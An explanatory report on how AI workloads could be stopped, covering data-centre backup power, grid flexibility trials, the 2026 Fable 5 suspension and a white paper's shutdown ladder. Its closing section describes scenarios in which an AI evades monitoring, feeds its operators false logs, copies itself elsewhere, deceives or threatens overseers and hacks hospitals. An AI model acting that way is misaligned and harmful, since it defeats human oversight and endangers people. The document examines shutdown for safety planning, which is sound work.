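At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt power line and caused a short circuit, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Equipment at both ends of the line disconnected it, then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

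About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centres. Their own equipment had detected the voltage dips and moved the load to backup power. The utility had not disconnected any of the data centres.

NERC describes several kinds of backup system. In a common design, power electronics switch the computers to a battery as soon as the grid voltage becomes abnormal, and switch them back if it recovers. Otherwise, the battery runs the computers until a generator starts and takes over. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of a battery, with a diesel engine that starts and connects before the flywheel slows too much. Staff at those sites usually have to reconnect to the grid by hand.

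Many data centres also count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switch the whole site to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it to the grid. In July 2024, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid for hours.

According to Power Magazine, operators set these systems to switch to battery power readily because switching costs almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers can be very expensive. They have also reused the same designs across campuses, so many sites react to a disturbance in the same way at the same time.

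A second event followed in February 2025. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states, put it at about 1,500 megawatts, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. Ireland had four smaller events between 2022 and 2025, the largest of 387 megawatts, according to Utility Dive.

The largest transfer of load to backup power so far in PJM's area came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Data centres moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup power, more than a fifth of the demand at the time in the area served by the local utility, Dominion. They returned to the grid within 30 minutes. These findings from PJM and Dominion are preliminary (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*).

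NERC and PJM describe demand moving to backup supply, not computers shutting down. Neither distinguishes AI machines from ordinary ones, so these events do not show whether the two respond differently.

### Why cutting the grid connection is not enough

If a utility deliberately disconnected a data centre with full backup, the site would switch to backup power much as the Virginia sites did. But grid power would not come back, so the site could run only as long as it had fuel.

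A large diesel generator burns very roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a site drawing 100 megawatts uses 25,000 litres an hour, or about 17 full road tankers a day. A government could stop the site by blocking fuel deliveries, but the site's own tanks might last a day or more, which is too slow if a model is already doing damage. Blocking fuel would also cut off any essential services in the building, because the ordinary servers there depend on the same supply.

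To stop the whole site quickly, someone must disconnect the generators too, as the fire department did in the UAE. The generator controls are inside the site, so this requires the operator's cooperation or physical entry. A campus with its own gas plant is even harder to stop, because it may not need fuel deliveries by road. Opening a switch on the grid should be enough to stop the accelerators only where they have no backup power, as at Microsoft's site near Atlanta.

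Disconnecting AI campuses also affects the surrounding grid. When a large load suddenly disappears, power stations briefly produce more than is being used, so the grid's frequency rises. The voltage rises as well. On 22 July 2026, a first group of data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid, and the resulting high voltage caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to switch to backup power. These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the total. Cutting off one AI campus without warning could therefore force a neighbouring data centre that hosts a bank's services onto its generators. Those services should keep running, but only if the backup works.

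PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes by reducing power generation, and the event caused no significant reliability problems. This suggests a large grid can absorb a disconnection of that size. The five largest AI sites in Epoch AI's inventory have a combined IT power of about 3,800 megawatts, almost the same as the load that left PJM's grid that morning, and they are spread over several states. Shutting them down in steps would strain the grid less than disconnecting them all at once.

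NERC warns that large loads reconnecting without coordination could also upset the balance between supply and demand, and advises grid operators to agree in advance how fast those loads may return. After a shutdown, a utility would therefore need to know which sites were allowed to restart and when.

New rules aim to keep data centres connected through brief faults. US federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for large computing loads by the end of 2026, and PJM expects in 2027 to see requirements for tolerating voltage dips. These would make accidental mass disconnections less likely, but they would not stop a data centre from using its generators during a long power cut.

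Under NERC's draft rules, the owners and operators of computing sites of 50 megawatts or more would also have to register if the sites connect to high-voltage lines. In an emergency, the register would help a government know whom to call about a site's power. It would not show which sites run AI, because the draft puts AI, ordinary software and cryptocurrency mining in a single category.

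## Trials of cutting AI power use while other jobs run

A grid switch cuts power to everything behind it, but software can slow or pause chosen jobs on a cluster while the others keep running. Since 2025, several companies have tested this on AI machines to relieve power grids, because a utility can connect a new data centre sooner if the site agrees to use less electricity when demand peaks. The trials were not meant to stop a dangerous model, but they are the only controlled experiments relevant to selective shutdown.

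### The Phoenix trial

In May 2025 Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centres' power use, ran a trial in one of Oracle's commercial cloud data centres in Phoenix, Arizona. Its partners included Oracle, Nvidia and the local utilities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the utilities asked for a 25 per cent power cut lasting three hours, with a gradual change over 15 minutes at either end. Emerald AI's program, Conductor, made this cut on 1 May and 3 May on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

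The team built four mixes of jobs using openly available models. Each mix combined training, inference and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular task. Every job had a label for how much of its average speed it could lose over three to six hours. Flex 0 jobs could lose none, Flex 1 up to 10 per cent, Flex 2 up to 25 per cent and Flex 3 up to half. Each mix filled 32 machines with eight GPUs each.

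| Job mix | Machines running inference | Flex 0 machines | Flex 1 | Flex 2 | Flex 3 | Most work the labels allow the mix to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

The last column is a calculation from the labels, assuming that every machine does the same amount of work. For mix 2 it is

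(4 × 25% + 14 × 50%) ÷ 32 = 25%.

So even if every job slowed as much as its label allowed, the cluster would still do between 62 and 75 per cent of its normal work. In mixes 1, 2 and 4, all the inference was labelled Flex 0, and the software did not slow it. In mix 3, inference was labelled as work that could wait, which suits a company processing a large file overnight better than one answering customers.

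The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all. It reports that the cluster met every power target and that no job slowed by more than its label allowed. One experiment re-enacted a Californian grid emergency from August 2020, cutting power by 15 per cent and then by a further 10 per cent.

The perfect score deserves some caution because Emerald AI was testing its own product. Most of the paper's authors work for the company, and the rest work for Nvidia, one of the utilities or the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. A later version appeared in the journal *Nature Energy*, so outside reviewers have presumably examined the method.

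### How the software selects jobs

Before the Phoenix events, the team gave each job its label and measured how its speed changed as its power fell. When a power reduction was due, Conductor used a simulation to compare ways of reaching the target within the labels' limits. It could slow a GPU by lowering its power limit, pause a job, or let a job continue on fewer GPUs.

Conductor then sent instructions to a small program on each machine. Either this program set the new power limit, or the job's own software saved a checkpoint and stopped. Conductor measured power and speed throughout, and brought the jobs back gradually when the event ended to avoid a new peak in demand.

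The team tried two rules for sharing out the cut. The "greedy" rule takes power from the most flexible jobs first, so it disturbs as few jobs as possible. The "fair" rule spreads the slowdown over the jobs in proportion to what their labels allow. In mix 1, the largest training job used eight of the 32 machines, and pausing it alone would save almost a quarter of the cluster's power. If the pause lasted three hours out of six, the job would lose half its work, the most its Flex 3 label allows.

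On 1 May Conductor used only pauses and smaller GPU allocations, while on 3 May it combined pauses with lower power limits. The 1 May result is more useful for planning a shutdown because a paused job has actually stopped. It is direct, small-scale evidence that an operator can stop some AI jobs while others on the same cluster keep running.

### Surprise cuts in London

A trial in London in December 2025 was harder. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes five days of tests on 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a site run by Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI. The cluster used 130 kilowatts. Jobs started and finished at unpredictable times, and Conductor did not have the schedule in advance. It had to learn, while the jobs were running, how much power each kind used.

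EPRI and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent 22 requests through a website, some of them without warning. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all. One surprise request simulated a lightning strike in August 2019 that led to about 1.1 million British customers losing power. The cluster cut its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* gives roughly 30 seconds, so the exact timing is a little uncertain. In another test, the cluster took about a minute to cut its power by 40 per cent.

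The longer requests were for cuts of 10 to 40 per cent lasting two to ten hours. Williams and colleagues report that high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, gives the figure as 98.8 per cent. That figure seems to refer to a ten-hour test in which the cluster cut its power use by only 10 per cent, so it is weaker evidence of how high-priority jobs would run during a 40 per cent cut.

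"Critical" here also meant only that a job had a high place in the queue, because Conductor took its priorities from SLURM, a program that many large clusters use to schedule jobs. Emerald AI and Nebius had selected the jobs as realistic examples, and the site was only just opening. All the models listed in the joint report were being fine-tuned, though Williams and colleagues also mention batches of inference. There is no sign that a hospital or bank was relying on any of these jobs.

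The largest claimed cut comes from CPower (2026), a company that pays businesses to reduce their electricity use. It announced that a cluster of Nvidia B200 servers had used up to 75 per cent less power while continuing its AI work. The announcement does not give the size of the cluster or how much the jobs slowed, so it adds little to the London results.

### When the work moves to another city

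Williams and colleagues also tested inference at two Oracle data centres, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago. Each had a 60-kilowatt cluster of 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs running the same openly available language model. A testing program that imitated users generated requests, and a load balancer sent each one to whichever cluster could answer sooner.

The team then limited every GPU in Ashburn to 375 watts for three hours. The GPUs there produced fewer words, and the load balancer automatically moved about a tenth of Ashburn's traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, a delay too short to notice.

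Cutting power at one site automatically moved part of the work to another, and Chicago's software started extra GPUs to handle it. This helps a grid operator in Virginia, but it would be a problem for someone trying to stop the model. A shutdown that begins with one building would therefore need to block the model at the load balancer, or at every site that hosts a copy, before reducing the power.

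### Google's agreements with utilities

Google has reduced power use in working data centres for several years. A 2024 US Department of Energy report found no other American examples of data centres adjusting their work to suit the grid, according to Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid*.

*Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers* (Mehra and Hasegawa, 2023) describes how Google cuts power use when a grid operator warns it of an expected shortage. Google's planning software sets hourly limits on non-urgent work in the affected data centres, such as processing YouTube videos, and that work waits or moves to a data centre on another grid. During the European gas shortage of winter 2022–23, Google made such cuts every day between 5 pm and 9 pm in five countries. Mehra and Hasegawa, who work for Google, write that the cuts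 did not slow Search, Google Cloud or Workspace, Google's office software.

If that is right, Google stopped some work without its ordinary cloud customers noticing, which is the closest thing to a selective shutdown on a shared site. However, Google published no measurements of how those customers' services performed. It also chose tasks of its own that it already knew could wait, and it usually had notice of the event.

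Google has since extended the method to AI, reducing the power used by machine learning during three grid events in Nebraska in 2024. It then announced agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, that specifically target machine learning (*How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*). By March 2026 it had contracts with five utilities for a total of 1 gigawatt of possible reductions, according to Terrell's *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (2026).

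Google has promised to be able to cut a gigawatt of power use, which is close to the entire IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, but some of that is for new data centres that are still waiting to connect. Actual cuts are less well documented. *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports one at a data centre in Oklahoma during a winter storm in early 2026, at the request of the local power authority.

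Google will not disclose the exact terms of the Indiana agreement. Plautz (2025), in *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*, found that the size, length and starting date of the reductions were blacked out in the public filings, so an outsider can't tell whether Google could stop a tenth of the AI work at a site or nearly all of it.

Google says that a data centre can be only so flexible, because Search, Maps and cloud customers in essential industries such as health care need high reliability. Terrell writes that Google limits or shifts "a portion" of its machine-learning work, and only at certain locations. Neither announcement says whether that work includes the models that outside developers run on Google's chips. If that work covers only Google's own jobs, the agreements are poor evidence that the company could quickly stop a customer's model.

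Bisnow describes machine learning as less critical than ordinary cloud work and easy to separate from it. The trials support the claim that it is easy to separate, at least on clusters set up for the purpose. It is reasonable to call training less critical, but not a model that a bank uses to check each payment.

### Who assigns the labels

The labels in these trials rank jobs by how well they tolerate delay. Long training jobs therefore get flexible labels, and models answering the public get strict ones. An operator who used the same labels in an emergency would pause the development of new models and protect those already in use, so a dangerous model already in use would be among the last to slow down.

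Jobs could carry different labels, such as the name of the model they run and whether a hospital or payment system depends on them. Conductor would need little change, because it already reads a label and applies a limit. Assigning the labels and preventing false ones would be much harder.

In Phoenix the team assigned the flexibility labels after consulting companies in the industry, and nobody had a reason to mislabel a job. Commercial customers might label flexible jobs as inflexible, because interruptions are expensive. Reuters' *Stressed US grid forcing data centers to get more flexible* (2026) cites a consultant's estimate that downtime at a data centre costs technology companies about $9,000 a minute. Colangelo and colleagues expect that customers will need lower prices or better access to chips before they accept flexible labels. Those rewards might persuade a developer to let a training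 job wait for three hours, but probably not to mark its main product as the first thing to switch off.

A cloud company may also be unable to check what a customer's machines are doing. It can see which account rents a machine, but a customer who rents whole machines can run its own scheduler and set its own priorities. The company could still stop every machine in the account, but to pause only one model, it would need the customer's labels or some other way to find out which machines are running it.

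The software in Phoenix also depended on programs running on the machines it controlled. The program that set the power limits ran alongside the jobs, and the training software had to respond to the request to save and stop. No one tested what would happen if a customer removed the power-limiting program, or if an AI system with enough control of its machine interfered with it.

Power meters can partly check whether a rack has stopped. In London, Nebius supplied readings from each rack every 20 seconds or every minute, and the team compared them with the GPUs' own readings. If an operator has ordered a rack to stop and the meter shows it drawing full power, something is still running. The meter can't show which model is running, and a small job on a busy rack would be hard to spot.

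### From a partial cut to a full stop

None of the published trials reduced a cluster's power to zero. The London cluster never went below about 60 per cent of its normal power, although a British customer with a "non-firm" grid connection agrees that the network may cut its supply completely. Studies of the benefits for the grid also assume partial cuts. Plautz reports that one influential estimate of how many new data centres the American grid could accept was based on each keeping at least half its power.

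A power cut also reduces computing by less than the size of the cut suggests. GPUs become more efficient when they run a little more slowly, so many jobs in Phoenix slowed only slightly when Conductor first lowered the power limit, though speed fell faster at lower limits. A cluster that has cut its power by 25 per cent may therefore still do well over 75 per cent of its usual work. An order to cut a set number of megawatts would be a poor way to stop a particular model, since the operator could comply by slowing everything else.

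The operator could comply with a request to use less grid power without slowing any computing. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists batteries and on-site generators among the ways a flexible data centre can reduce its use of grid power. Reuters reported that during a storm in the winter of 2025–26, the US Department of Energy told data centres in PJM's area to free up power by running on their backup generators.

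Pausing works better than slowing, and nothing in the Phoenix method seems to prevent an operator from pausing every job of a chosen kind. But the software saves a checkpoint first and is designed to resume the job later. In an emergency, the operator would also have to remove the job from the queue and lock the checkpoint, or the model could start running again as soon as the event ended.

The London results also may not hold at much larger sites. The whole London cluster used slightly less power than one rack in Microsoft's Fairwater design, and New Carlisle has about 8,000 times the cluster's IT power. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius call the test a pilot and expect larger sites to be more complicated, because the operator must coordinate cooling and electrical equipment for thousands of GPUs. Cutting 500 megawatts might disturb a building's cooling, even though cutting 50 kilowatts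 does not.

A better test may come from a 96-megawatt site in Virginia, more than 700 times the size of the London cluster. Nvidia, Emerald AI and the data centre company Digital Realty planned to open it in 2026 (World Economic Forum, 2026). However, because the site is for AI, it would still not show how stopping accelerators affects other services in the same data centre, such as hospital records.

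The Phoenix cluster was inside an ordinary cloud region. At about 400 watts per GPU, its chips used at most around 100 kilowatts, so the cut was no more than about 25 kilowatts. Oracle's other customers in Phoenix probably noticed nothing, but Colangelo and colleagues measured only the AI jobs. They write that tests are still needed with data from a full data centre and from several zones.

### Buildings with several tenants

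In each of these trials, one controller could reach every machine in the cluster. That is often impossible in a colocation facility, because the building's owner doesn't control the tenants' servers. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) notes that these facilities have no central body to coordinate a slowdown across all the machines, and that they use more than half of the electricity consumed by American data centres.

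The obstacle is smaller than that share suggests, because a single company sometimes rents a whole building, as Microsoft apparently does near Atlanta, and can pause jobs there much as Oracle or Nebius could. In a building with 20 tenants, the owner can cut a power feed, but only the tenant running the model can pause it and leave its own database running. A government might have to contact all 20 to find out which tenant that is.

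Utilities face a similar problem when they want several data centres to reduce power together. The World Economic Forum reports that the city utility in Santa Clara, California, has Emerald AI manage reductions for major data centres. So separate owners will accept instructions from a common intermediary if they get something in return, here larger power connections. The arrangement is unusual, though. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reports that utilities and hyperscalers were still looking for common operating guidelines in June.

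*Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026) reports that Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance in September to promote flexible data centres, with 18 members from the AI and energy industries. Sivaram runs Emerald AI, which would profit if its approach became standard. A shared signal for reducing power could also carry an emergency instruction to pause a named model, but each tenant would have to connect its scheduler to the system beforehand and agree on who may send it.

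## Cases in which a model or customer was deliberately cut off

The power trials paused jobs that nobody urgently needed. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer worldwide in a single evening because of a US government order. The clouds hosting them kept running. Of the deliberate cut-offs so far, this one comes closest to what a government might order against a dangerous model.

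### What the government ordered

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with potentially harmful tasks, such as breaking into computers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

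On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. According to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, he told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not require Anthropic to switch the models off, and American citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5.

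The restriction was still very broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore applied to a hospital in Paris, a French doctor on a short visit to Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff.

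### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic says it suspended the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Checking is even harder when a model is built into another company's software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to the models, if foreign employees or contractors can use them even indirectly.

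Suppose all 2,000 staff at an American hospital use a program that summarises patients' records, and 60 of them are foreign nationals. Every request reaches Anthropic through the hospital's one account, so Anthropic can block all 2,000 people or none. The hospital may know who the 60 are, but it would have to build a check into its own software to block only them.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was much easier to enforce than the earlier restriction, because Anthropic only had to know which accounts belonged to those organisations. An order that names customers can therefore be narrow in practice. If an order instead depends on personal details the provider doesn't hold, it will probably cut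 off many people it was not meant to affect.

### How quickly the models went offline

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its status page announced the suspension about three and a half hours later, at 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) records that AWS posted its own notice at 9:26 pm, about four hours after the letter. The models may have stopped responding before these announcements, since CXM's *What Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026) mentions accounts that Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply.

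Anthropic sold Fable 5 through its own chat service, coding tool and developer platform, and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry. AWS offered it through both Bedrock and a version of Anthropic's platform (AWS, 2026). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had built Fable 5 into its programming assistant, Copilot.

Lutnick's letter was addressed only to Anthropic, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the uncertainty this created for cloud companies. AWS revoked access "for all users in all regions" because Anthropic asked it to. Cutting the model off completely therefore required several companies to block it, each in its own service.

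The cut was limited to specific models. AWS told customers that all its other models were unaffected, and its notice listed an incident only for Bedrock. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot but kept older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A bank that ran its database on AWS and called Opus 4.8 from the same region should have had no disruption to either.

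The suspension may have put extra load on the older models as customers switched to them. IsDown (2026) lists a higher rate of errors on Opus 4.8 just over an hour after Anthropic announced the suspension. However, it lists similar errors on Claude models on several days in the previous week, so this is weak evidence that the suspension caused the errors.

Anthropic and its partners blocked only the models' interfaces, so the accelerators probably stayed on and served other models. The order also let Anthropic's American employees keep running Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside the company. Blocking a model's interface would stop outsiders from misusing the model and would halt any outside program that has to call it at every step, but it would not stop a model that was already causing harm from inside the developer's own systems.

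### How access returned

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. The suspension lasted 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Government approves a list of organisations |
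| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations; talks continue on other partners |

Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through the three clouds as soon as possible. AWS access returned soon afterwards, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows the model answering requests there on 1 July. Restarting a model after such a block is far easier than restarting a data centre, because the machines and files are still in place. This is good for customers, but it also means the block lasts only as long as every company involved maintains it.

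SC Magazine UK reports that Fable 5 came back with a system for verifying users' nationality. Anthropic mentions no such system in its account and says the model returned for users globally. If Anthropic did not build one, a similar order would probably cut off everyone again.

Anthropic did add a narrower control. The government's concern had begun with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise this technique and says it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

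The final restriction applied to one kind of request and let the model's other uses continue, though Anthropic says the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Withdrawing the model took an evening, but Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence and agreeing on the change. In an emergency, an operator might have to stop the whole model first and work out a narrower restriction later.

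The suspension may also have removed little risk. Anthropic tested other models, including its own older ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, anyone who wanted this help could get it elsewhere throughout the 19 days. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026), but he did not describe it in any detail.

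### What happened to hospitals and banks

Some of the strongest claims of harm came from Britain. The Next Web reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers there had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. It's hard to tell how serious this was. According to CXM, the MP Alistair Carns wrote on the evening of the suspension that British hospitals had been "piloting" the model. Even if he was right, a hospital running a pilot usually still has its old way of working.

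Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. Few hospitals could have connected a new model to patient care, trained their staff and given up the previous method in that time. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if someone withdrew a model that hospitals had used for a year, since by then they might have fewer staff who could do the work without it.

Banks were more likely to be affected by losing Mythos 5. AWS offered it to customers who already had Mythos Preview, an earlier model that some large American banks were using to look for weaknesses in their software. JPMorgan was a Glasswing partner, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive had confirmed in April that his bank had access, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Some of these banks may have had Mythos 5 for three days before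 losing it. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order affected none of its other models.

Losing such a tool might delay a security repair, but it wouldn't stop payments. British banks probably had even less to lose, because they still had no access to Mythos in late May, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE’s Bailey says*. But Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of America's allies. That harm would not appear in any list of outages, because a bank or hospital with an undiscovered weakness works normally until someone attacks it.

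In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress warned Lutnick that businesses and public agencies had come to rely on frontier models in health care, critical infrastructure and other fields. They did not name any hospital or utility that the suspension had disrupted.

The clearest complaint from a named customer came from Legion, which makes legal software. According to SC Magazine UK, Legion sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that the order had unlawfully disrupted its business because developers in its Canadian team had lost access. The case concerns software development and provides little evidence about essential services, but it shows how some of a company's workers can lose their tools because of where they live or what passports they hold.

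Some customers may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. A company can set its software to use the newest model automatically, so a program that called Opus 4.8 on 8 June might have been calling Fable 5 a day or two later. National Law Review advised companies to check model names, shortcuts and the rules that route requests between models. Essential services would ideally do this before a shutdown, because staff might otherwise discover the dependence when the program failed.

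Switching to an older model can also cause problems, because it may give worse answers, refuse different requests or use other software less reliably. Gartner, a consultancy, advised customers not to rely on automatic switching to Anthropic's other models. It suggested choosing a substitute for each task and pausing any task that could not tolerate the change. A clinic could probably accept slightly worse drafts of doctors' letters, since a doctor reads them anyway, but it would need to test the older model before using it in a program that changes prescriptions without review.

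### Pauses by the developers themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped some of their own AI work. In September 2026 OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. In tool-using inference, a model runs code, searches the web or operates another program instead of only writing an answer. Anthropic paused some of its training environments in 2026, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score.

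OpenAI based its cutoff partly on what the model was doing. Its less capable models could continue, and so could inference that used no tools. If a developer applied the same rule to its customers, a bank's assistant could still draft replies to complaints, but it could no longer look up a payment in the bank's records unless the bank switched to an older, less capable model.

Anthropic's pause and the June suspension affected different parts of AI computing. Stopping a training environment halts some work on future models, but the developer can keep offering finished ones. In June, customers lost access to two finished models, but the government's order put no general limit on training. An operator who wants to stop both training and customer use must act on each separately, even when they run on the same machines.

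A developer can make either kind of pause by ending its own jobs. No cloud company has to touch another customer's machines, so the pause is unlikely to disrupt, for example, a hospital's database. But the developer also decides which jobs the pause covers, and outsiders would need access to its job records to check that all of them had stopped.

### When Microsoft cut off single customers

On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled certain services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure.

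Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. A subscription is a division within a customer's account, so Microsoft could stop some of the customer's computing without closing the whole account. This was possible only because the work Microsoft objected to was in subscriptions it could identify.

The cut was also slow. Smith announced it seven weeks after the first article, and the Guardian later reported that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of that article. An AI developer with the same warning could copy a model to another provider before its account closed. A provider trying to stop a dangerous model would therefore need to block copying before telling the customer its plan.

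Microsoft acted faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later the company's employees lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams messaging. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend the services. Microsoft restored them by the end of the month.

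Nayara supplies fuel, so an interruption could in principle affect the public, but the dispute was about office software and company data, not the equipment that refines oil. If Nayara was right about the law, then as in the Fable 5 case, a provider facing legal risk cut off more than it had to, and the customer had to ask for the service back.

In all these cases, the company that could stop the service was willing to do so, and its management software worked. None shows what would happen if a developer or cloud company refused, or if the software failed. If Lutnick's letter had arrived during the AWS outage of October 2025, Anthropic might have had trouble even asking AWS to withdraw the models.

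## Who could order a shutdown and what it would reach

If a developer or cloud company refused to stop a dangerous AI system, a government would have to make the company comply or stop the machines itself. In a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues say American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. They think the realistic way to deal with an unwilling company is through the courts, and they call cutting the grid connection "at best a weak backstop".

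### From monitoring to the power grid

The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials, voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
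| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
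| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses machines abroad |

Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. It would be needed only if the earlier steps failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or the people in charge might not agree in time that they had lost control.

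If each of these four had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, all four would coincide in only one emergency in 10,000. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could cause them itself, by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order the shutdown, so the real chance could be much higher.

In one scenario, a firm runs an adapted model in a colocation facility. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and sends the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong. If the building's owner then cut all the power, every other tenant's machines would shut down too. A hospital the AI had broken into could also lose access to its records because of the shutdown.

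The ladder does not account for harm to other tenants. The only failures it lists are ways the AI might keep running, so a step that stopped the AI and twenty other tenants would count as a success. This harm may be easier to limit in a colocation facility than in a hyperscaler's hall. Colocation tenants usually rent particular racks or a fenced-off area with its own power circuits, so the owner can cut off one firm if it knows which one. In a hyperscaler's hall, software decides where each customer's work runs, and one circuit may supply many customers.

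Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail today, including the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Their white paper is mostly about how long it takes to find the right machines and get permission to shut them off. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", but he is describing the physical act of pulling a plug or blocking a connection.

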